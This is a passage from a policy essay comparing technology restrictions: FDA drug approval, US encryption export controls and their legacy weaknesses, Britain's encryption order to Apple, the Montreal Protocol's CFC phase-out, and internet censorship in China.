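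Other outsiders had less success. In 1977 the FDA, anxious to protect unborn children after thalidomide, advised companies to leave women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. It kept this policy until 1993, so doctors knew less about how drugs affected women. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that dying patients had no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. Political pressure worked better than lawsuits, but it required many organised supporters, which patients with rare diseases seldom have.

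### OxyContin and colchicine

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. The label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, had no clinical trial to support this claim, but its salespeople used it to reassure doctors. Users soon found that they could crush the tablets to get the whole dose at once. The FDA removed the claim from the label in 2001. The FDA official who oversaw the review later went to work for Purdue, which suggests regulatory capture but does not prove it. In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

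Hundreds of thousands of Americans have since died of opioid overdoses, many from heroin or fentanyl rather than prescription pills. The economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell estimated OxyContin's part in this by looking at five states where doctors had to write opioid prescriptions on special forms and send a copy to the state. Purdue marketed the drug less in those states and sold about half as much per person there as elsewhere. Overdose deaths in those states also grew much more slowly for two decades. The state paperwork probably saved many people whom the federal approval process had failed to protect.

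A much smaller decision harmed patients with gout. They had used colchicine for centuries, and American companies sold it without FDA approval because it was older than the modern rules. In 2006 the FDA began pressing companies to get approval for such drugs. URL Pharma ran a one-week trial with 185 patients, won approval in 2009 and received three years of exclusive rights for treating gout attacks. The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market. The price rose from about 9 cents a tablet to $4.85.

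In return, patients got a trial showing that a low dose worked as well as the traditional high dose with fewer side effects, and a new label warning about dangerous combinations with other drugs. But the FDA could have paid for such a trial, or issued the warnings itself, for far less than the price rise cost, so most of the extra money was profit beyond what was needed to get these benefits. Asthma patients also faced higher prices when rules to protect the ozone layer took cheap inhalers off the market.

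Slow licensing limits competition, which lets drug makers earn extra profit even on copies of old drugs. Mulligan reports that generics sold for only 6 percent less than the brand when one generic maker was approved, but 48 percent less when two were. The typical application to sell a generic took 42 months in 2015. In 2017 the FDA began to give priority to markets with few competitors, and average approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month.

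### The agency in 2026

The FDA has no permanent commissioner. Marty Makary resigned from the post earlier in 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner as acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner until President Trump's term ends, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency also has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after the layoffs and early retirements of 2025.

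The FDA still approves plenty of drugs, including 22 new ones between July and September, according to *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026). But the typical approval now rests on less evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 drugs have most often been approved with a single supporting study. Approval based on early signs of benefit, which AIDS activists won for desperate patients, has also become routine. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades expanded the use of an existing drug based on such signs, and went through the regular route instead of accelerated approval. The regular route generally doesn't require companies to confirm afterwards that patients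 live longer.

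## Controls on encryption

The United States restricted exports of encryption because it worked so well that American intelligence agencies could not break it. The FDA, by contrast, keeps a medicine off the market if its maker can't show that it works.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret number, can read it. The method can be public as long as the key is not. An eavesdropper who knows the method can still try every possible key, so the number of possible keys limits how secure the message can be. Engineers measure key length in bits, each a 0 or a 1, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

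### 40 bits and 128 bits

A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possible numbers, and a 128-bit key is one of 2¹²⁸. Suppose a computer tests a billion keys a second, which is easy for modern hardware:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A 128-bit key is 2⁸⁸ times as strong as a 40-bit key, or roughly 300 trillion trillion times. An eavesdropper with a thousand computers, each testing a billion keys a second, could try every 40-bit key in about a second. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

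A 40-bit key was weak even against the slower computers of the 1990s. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the 40-bit key to a test transaction from Netscape's web browser. The search took eight days and used spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

### Encryption as a munition

Code-breakers helped the Allies win the Second World War, and afterwards governments treated cipher machines as military equipment. The United States put encryption on its Munitions List with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the applications. In a statement included in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a State Department official explained that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets,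 including terrorists and drug smugglers as well as foreign armies, to hide vital information.

By the 1990s ordinary people needed encryption to shop and bank online. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home, but software companies that wanted to sell the same programs abroad needed government approval. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on quick approval for exports with 40-bit keys. Netscape and Microsoft then each made a browser with strong encryption for the United States and Canada and a version with weak "export-grade" encryption for everyone else. Users had to declare where they lived to download the strong version, so many Americans used the weak one too.

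Lotus, which made office software, found another way to satisfy the NSA. The export version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of those bits along with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search about 17 million times as many keys. Lotus announced this in 1996, but a Swedish newspaper reported the following year that members of Sweden's parliament had been using Notes without knowing that the NSA could read part of each key.

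The American government, armed forces and companies kept strong encryption throughout, as did anyone in the United States who made the effort to get it. Foreign armies could build their own ciphers, and from 1997 the American government also allowed many foreign banks to have strong encryption. Those with the least access were largely foreign individuals, small businesses and campaign groups.

Independent programmers had more to fear from the rules than large companies with export lawyers did. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and others soon spread it over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to prosecute him for exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996.

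### The Clipper chip

Export rules could not stop Americans from using strong encryption among themselves, which worried the police. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls using a secret algorithm with 80-bit keys.

Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would keep a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury. At the start of each call, the chip sent out that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both halves, combine them and decrypt the call. Splitting the copy meant that a corrupt official at one office could not decrypt calls alone.

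Clipper was voluntary, but the administration planned to buy the phones for its own use and to make them easy to export. Foreign companies had little apparent reason to want a phone to which the US government held a spare key. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the part of the signal that carried the locked key, which would let them use the government-designed cipher in a way the police could not decrypt. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones.

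The administration still wanted spare keys after Clipper failed. In late 1996 it moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit encryption more easily for two years if they promised to develop products with spare keys. In 1997 the FBI's director asked Congress to require access to encryption sold within the United States. The House Intelligence Committee voted for such a rule, which would have restricted Americans as well as foreigners, but the full House never did.

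### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in Berkeley, California. The rules covered encryption but not *one-way hash functions*, which turn data into a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build a cipher from almost any hash function. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function itself, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

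Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the code, for an academic paper about it and for a set of instructions in English. It did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued in 1995.

The Commerce Department's later rules were just as strange. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could read it. Exporting code on a floppy disk required a licence, even if the same code could be exported in print without one. PGP's supporters got around this by publishing its code as books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages.

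Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. The rules barred applicants from appealing a decision in court, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) notes that a constitutional claim was about the only way around this.

Bernstein argued that code is speech and that the government can't make people get a licence before they speak. John Locke had made much the same objection to book licensing three centuries earlier. The government answered that code differs from other writing because it can directly control a machine.

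A district court sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher compared programmers writing code to mathematicians writing equations. She objected most to the officials' unlimited discretion. She cited evidence that software companies had kept quiet about the system because they felt "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators". She added that the rules might affect the rights of everyone who relied on encryption for privacy.

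Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He pointed out that most people want encryption code to hide messages rather than to discuss the code, and said Bernstein should have challenged only how the rules applied to him. Nelson's description fits a web browser very well but poorly fits Snuffle, which could not run.

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never ruled on the question. A different appeals court held in 2000 that code is protected speech, but MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* still treats Bernstein's district court win as the leading case on encryption.

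### Business and foreign competition

The White House had announced on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the order for a rehearing, that it would drop most of the controls. The risk of losing in court probably influenced the decision, but businesses had been pressing for looser controls for years. By then, 258 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

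American software companies complained that customers abroad could buy encryption from someone else, and they were right. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The German company Brokat profited from the US restrictions by building much of its business on strengthening the weak encryption in American browsers for online banking.

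The 56-bit compromise had also lost credibility. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

New rules in January 2000 let companies sell encryption of any key length to most private buyers abroad after a single review. Anyone could post free encryption source code online after notifying the government. People who opposed the controls on principle won after they gained rich allies, as had happened in the campaign against Prohibition. The government still required licenses for some exports and banned exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. In 2026 it turned to export controls again, this time for AI models.

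### What the agencies gained

The best argument for the controls is that they didn't need to stop everyone. A foreign army could write its own cipher, but a drug smuggler or a minor official would probably use whatever came with the computer. If that was 40-bit encryption, the NSA could break it easily enough to search a great deal of traffic. Each year that the controls delayed strong encryption was therefore valuable, even if it was bound to spread.

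Outsiders can't measure this benefit, because the agencies' successes are secret. The nearest thing to an independent check came in 1996 from a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government. Most of the committee's members had security clearances and received secret briefings. The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, but concluded that wider use would do more good than harm and recommended relaxing the controls gradually. It also thought people could debate the policy sensibly without seeing the secret information.

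In 2000, the year the controls loosened, American courts began counting wiretaps that encountered encryption. They reported 22 that year, and police got the content in all of them. That is mild evidence against police fears about encryption, though few criminals had encrypted phones at the time and the figures exclude foreign intelligence.

The NSA also found other ways to read encrypted communications. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a government could break a common type of 1024-bit key used to set up private connections. Public-key systems like this need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers, so a 1024-bit key is weaker than its length suggests. Leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having broken such keys. The export controls probably helped American intelligence in the 1990s, but nobody outside the agencies can say how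 much, and the NSA adapted when the controls ended.

### What export-grade encryption left behind

A browser and a website start a secure connection by agreeing on a method that both support. Many websites kept supporting the export-grade methods for the sake of old browsers, and nobody removed them after 2000. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways an attacker on the network could use these old methods to break into connections between up-to-date browsers and ordinary websites.

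The FREAK attack, which became public in March 2015, exploited 512-bit export-grade keys. Scans at the time found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that one vulnerable server was connected to the online voting system for that month's state election in New South Wales, Australia. An attacker could have used that server to interfere with votes, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

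Two months later Adrian and colleagues announced Logjam, a similar weakness in another way of agreeing on keys. It affected about 45,000 of the 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular web domains (8.4 percent), and 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates. After a week of preparatory computing, the team could break an individual export-grade connection in about a minute.

The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, affected 33 percent of all secure web servers. *The SSL DROWN Attack* (2017) explains that 16 percent still allowed connections using an obsolete protocol from the 1990s. Another 17 percent shared a key with a server that did, such as the same company's email server. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, who discovered DROWN, concluded that all three kinds of cryptography weakened for export had now endangered modern connections, and advised against weakening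 cryptography again.

These figures measure exposure rather than known victims. A year after DROWN became public, nobody had reported a real attack. Website operators also deserve some of the blame, since they could have switched off the old options at any time in the previous fifteen years. But without the export rules, there would have been far fewer weak options to switch off. The rules were meant to protect Americans' security, yet Americans were exposed along with everyone else. Browser makers soon blocked the weak keys, but some servers were slower to change. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found that roughly a quarter of the sites with the worst grade still supported export-grade or similarly weak encryption.

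### Britain's order to Apple

The current dispute in Britain is about who holds encryption keys rather than how long the keys are. Apple normally keeps the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can open the backups when a court or minister approves a warrant. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP), keeps the keys for most data only on the customer's devices, where Apple cannot access them.

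In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes court documents showing that the order covered users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in Britain in February, and challenged the order.

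American officials objected strongly because the order covered Americans too. President Trump called it "something that you hear about with China". The Home Office dropped the order and issued another, which reportedly covers only British users. The American rules of the 1990s gave foreigners the weaker product, but Britain's order now leaves British users with less protection than foreigners, who had the American government to argue for them.

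The government's case resembles the argument for Clipper. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a spokesperson's argument that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, that "the online world is no different", and that terrorists and child abusers should not be beyond the reach of the law. Police have a stronger argument than the NSA had over exports, because they need a warrant for each account and the crimes are serious. But if Apple keeps a key it can use for the police, a hacker or a dishonest employee might steal it. ADP matters most to people with a particular reason to fear this, such as journalists and their sources.

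Nobody outside the government can check how many investigations need these backups. For almost two years the government would not admit that the order existed, and Apple could not legally discuss it. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), Britain's information regulator, the ICO, let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held any documents about the order.

Outsiders have had some success in court. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own case in March 2025, and Apple filed a new challenge in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the judges inferred the government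 had itself authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, so hostile states and criminals would learn little from confirmation.

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents are still secret. New users in Britain cannot turn on ADP. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off or lose access to their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline by the day of the ruling.

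## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals protected people in every country, including those that had never produced them. Export rules on encryption, by contrast, served American intelligence agencies by leaving foreigners with weaker protection. The phase-out is the strongest evidence among the eight cases that restricting a technology can benefit nearly everyone.

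CFCs were a safety improvement when chemists working for General Motors developed them in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs do not burn and are barely poisonous. By the 1970s manufacturers were putting them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and using them to clean circuit boards.

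In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happened to the gas afterwards. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. There the radiation splits the CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

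The second reaction frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The damage is worst over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winter winds there traps very cold air, and clouds form in it that help chlorine destroy ozone. In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

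### A weak treaty that governments could tighten

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere. It required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it from mid-1998. But it also required governments to review the limits regularly in light of new science. In 1990 they agreed to end CFCs in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

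Governments could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bound every member without further ratification. From 1990 the vote also needed a majority of developing countries and a majority of richer ones, so neither group could impose terms on the other. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, each of the five nuclear powers can block an amendment.

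Trade rules made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stop exporting CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty would lose both suppliers and customers unless it could show that it was keeping to the limits anyway. South Korea, which depended on exporting manufactured goods, joined in 1992, in large part because of the trade rules.

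China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, objecting that richer countries had caused nearly all the damage and now wanted poorer ones to pay for more expensive refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as new machinery for a factory that makes foam. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

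A country that breaks the rules goes before a committee of ten members, two from each region. The committee usually offers help first and holds penalties in reserve. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time, other governments restricted its exports and paid much of the cost of closing its factories. The factories stopped production at the end of 2000.

Every country has since ratified the treaty. In a summary of its November 2026 meeting, the Ozone Secretariat reports that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

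### The world avoided

In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which nobody had restricted these chemicals and production had grown by 3 percent a year. That world would have lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By then, a fair-skinned person in Washington, D.C., would burn after about five minutes in the summer sun.

Researchers have used simulations like these to estimate how much disease the treaty prevents. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues calculated in 2013 that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing two million cases of skin cancer a year, 14 percent of the cases that would otherwise occur. In 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty and its later amendments would prevent 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.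 Only about one in 190 of these cancers would have been fatal, since most are easy to treat.

These totals probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved, because they compare it with no restrictions at all. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already banned CFCs in most spray cans around 1980, and other countries would surely have acted as more people fell ill. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries cut their use in the late 1980s by more than the treaty demanded, as they would if they were simply following their own interests. That is a good argument about rich countries in the early years, but a weaker one about China and India, whose use of CFCs was small but growing quickly, and which joined only after others had offered to pay. Even if the treaty deserves credit for only a small part of the modelled benefit, the gain is enormous.

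The benefits were slightly unequal, because people with pale skin get far more skin cancer and so gained most from its prevention. But ultraviolet radiation also damages crops and causes cataracts in people of every skin colour. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the UN's 2022 assessment estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century.

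The same assessment projected when ozone would return to its 1980 level if current policies continue. The dates, as given in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, are:

| Region | Expected recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Antarctic | Around 2066 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Rest of the world | 2040 |

The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

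A single year is weak evidence of the trend. In 2025, the ozone deficit in the Antarctic hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, unusual winds made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of records. Newman, who still works on the measurements, told NOAA that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 levels.

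### Who paid for the switch

The overall cost was small. In 1988 the EPA expected compliance to cost the United States about $21 billion and to bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) points out that, by the EPA's figures, the country would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had complied.

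Some of the cost became profit for chemical companies. The EPA gave permits to existing CFC producers for free, and prices rose as supply shrank. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover this windfall. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and was well placed to sell the replacements, had opposed regulation for years but came to support it in 1986.

The clearest losers were people with asthma in the United States. Their inhalers used CFCs to propel the medicine, which the treaty allowed as an essential use until good alternatives existed. Albuterol is the usual treatment for a sudden attack. The first American albuterol inhaler with a hydrofluoroalkane (HFA) propellant went on sale in 1996, according to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*, and cheap generic CFC inhalers stayed on sale beside it. In 2005 the FDA announced that it would ban CFC albuterol inhalers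 after 31 December 2008.

Albuterol was decades old, but the HFA inhalers were under patent. Dooley (2006) reported in *The Beat* that they could cost up to three times as much and were in short supply. The ban virtually eliminated generic inhalers from the market, according to *Trends in Inhaler Prescriptions and Associated Cost in the United States*, and the FDA did not approve a generic HFA albuterol inhaler until 2020.

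In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Anupam Jena, Oliver Ho, Dana Goldman and Pinar Karaca-Mandic measured the effect of the ban on CFC inhalers, using insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for nearly 150,000 patients with asthma. Patients' average out-of-pocket payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, then fell to $21 by the end of 2010. For every $10 increase, the share of adults using an albuterol inhaler fell by about 0.9 percentage points, and the share of children by about 0.5. Visits to hospitals and doctors for asthma did not change measurably.

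That last finding is reassuring only for people with private insurance, because the study included no one else. Uninsured patients had to pay the whole price rise, and Jena and colleagues thought the effect on them needed further research. Some of them had relied on Primatene Mist, an inhaler sold without a prescription since 1956. Sales stopped at the end of 2011, and the FDA did not approve a replacement until November 2018, according to *A Dose-Ranging Study of Epinephrine Hydrofluroalkane Metered-Dose Inhaler (Primatene® MIST)*. For almost seven years, someone who could not afford a doctor had no similar inhaler to buy. Many doctors thought Primatene was a poor treatment, but it was better than nothing during an asthma attack.

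Critics said the ban on CFC inhalers would do very little for the environment, as Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* notes. They were probably right, since inhalers contained a tiny fraction of the CFCs the world had once used. *JAMA Internal Medicine*'s editors thought that the ecological benefit was unclear but that manufacturers had certainly profited, according to OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015).

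The FDA had reasons to ban CFC inhalers. Hardly anyone still made CFCs pure enough for medicine, and a permanent American exemption would have looked bad while poorer countries were closing their factories. But the FDA could have waited for the patents on the new inhalers to expire, or Congress could have paid the difference in price. The Multilateral Fund compensated manufacturers in poorer countries, but no similar fund helped uninsured Americans with asthma.

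### Smugglers and a secret source in China

The staggered deadlines created a black market. After 1995 American companies could no longer make CFCs for ordinary use, but factories in China and India could legally do so until 2010, and Russia was still producing them. Tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The American tax on CFCs exceeded $5 a pound by 1995, so smugglers who avoided it could undercut dealers who paid it. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs could be legally imported with approval. Others declared that a shipment was passing through to another country and then sold it in Florida.

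Estimates of the CFCs smuggled into the United States in the mid-1990s range from 10,000 to 20,000 tons a year, a small fraction of the roughly 300,000 tons Americans had used each year before the treaty. Police and customs officers pursued importers and dealers rather than drivers. The illegal trade faded as old cars were scrapped, because new cars used a different refrigerant and nobody wanted CFCs for their own sake, whereas bootleggers under Prohibition had lasting demand for alcohol.

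A more serious breach came to light in 2018. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They could tell from air samples taken in Hawaii that somebody was cheating, but not exactly where.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace a rise in emissions of about 7,000 tons a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest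 may have come from places no station could observe.

The Chinese government inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen to about a quarter below their 2014–2018 average, roughly their level before the rise. Outsiders had found the breach without China's permission, and the government had corrected it within about two years.

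### Why it was comparatively painless

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could end the supply by regulating those companies. Ordinary people could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. Inspectors did not have to search homes, as Prohibition agents sometimes did, and the rules did not create an offence that many poor people were likely to commit.

Substitutes also arrived faster than industry had predicted. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based products or redesign the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Some early substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so in 2016 the members amended the treaty to reduce those too.

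States had little reason to cheat for the sake of power, because a secret stock of CFCs would not help a government threaten its neighbours or spy on its citizens. The treaty has no general exemption for armed forces, though they could keep using existing stocks of halons, related chemicals that put out fires. Airlines still use halon 1301 because nothing else works as well on aircraft, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Few technologies meet all these conditions, and AI may not be one of them.

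The treaty works less well where the conditions are weaker. It does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that the typical leak is 3.6 percent of production, and production is growing. If nothing changes, they expect ozone outside the polar regions to recover about seven years late (range 6 to 11 years). To reduce these leaks, governments would have to police working factories, which is much harder than closing a production line.

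The phase-out is also short of money and monitoring. The treaty's technical panel first estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat's August note. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new, according to the Secretariat. Governments could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations, many of which would be in the global South, or on stronger measures against smuggling.

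## Internet control in China and Iran

China and Iran control the internet mainly through companies, and they do it to limit what their citizens can read and say. The phase-out of CFCs also worked through companies, but governments could achieve it by regulating a few factories and asking very little of the public.

### How China's filter works

The Chinese government cannot punish a foreign newspaper, so it blocks the newspaper's website. Since 2003, the Ministry of Public Security has run a blocking system, known as the Great Firewall, that stops computers in China from reaching particular sites or pages abroad. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that in the mid-2010s the system blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, as well as nine of the twenty leading news sites.

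Inside China, the government holds companies responsible for what their users post. Social media firms have to hire censors, filter keywords and delete posts when officials tell them to. A firm that lets too much through can lose its business, so it has a strong reason to delete anything doubtful. The London Stationers had a similar commercial reason to search for illegal books.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishment, which falls mostly on journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings. Flooding means drowning out bad news. Roberts and her colleagues estimated that government workers write about 448 million distracting posts a year under false names.

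Most people mainly encounter friction, which makes information slower or more expensive to get, but not impossible. Anyone in China can get past the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through a computer abroad. In the mid-2010s VPNs were free or cost up to $25 a month, yet surveys found that only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents used one. Only half of urban internet users knew the firewall existed. Many people who knew they could evade it but didn't said in surveys that they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble, and very few said they were afraid.

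People who used VPNs were richer, younger and better educated than average, and more likely to work for a foreign company. Roberts therefore calls the firewall "a regressive tax". The government makes it more regressive by disrupting some cheaper VPNs at sensitive times, such as the annual meeting of parliament in March.

These surveys are now about ten years old. In 2017 the Chinese government ordered VPN providers to get official approval, and courts have since imprisoned some unlicensed sellers. Companies can still rent approved international lines, so staff at a multinational can reach sites that a shopkeeper can't.

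Chinese citizens support some of these controls, such as those on spam and pornography, but most do not support censorship of their own conversations. They can't vote to end it, but public anger has occasionally led the government to back down. In 2009 the government planned to require filtering software called Green Dam on every new computer, but it dropped the requirement for home computers after Chinese users and foreign manufacturers complained.

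### Free access for students in Beijing

Few people evade the firewall, perhaps because they don't miss what it blocks. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this explanation with 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, starting in late 2015. They set aside 331 students who already used a VPN or something similar and who came from richer and better-connected families than the rest, as Roberts's account would predict. They gave a random two thirds of the remaining 1,476 a good VPN, free for 18 months.

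Only 55 percent of the students who received the VPN and nothing else ever activated it. Cost and inconvenience don't explain the low uptake. Setup took less than a minute, and 86 percent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Students who actively used the VPN mostly used it for Google and social media, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

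Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites, but the newsletters had almost no effect. For the next two months they sent quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students who had switched on the VPN then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, a little under half the 12.9 minutes averaged by paying subscribers in the United States.

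The students kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free VPN ran out, 23 percent of those who had received both the VPN and the encouragement paid to renew it. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that the students were also 42 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Their trust in the government was 21 percent lower, but they were no more likely to protest.

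Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works partly by keeping people from learning that they would value the information it hides. A student who has never read an uncensored newspaper has little reason to pay for access to one. Low demand for VPNs is therefore poor evidence that the firewall does no harm.

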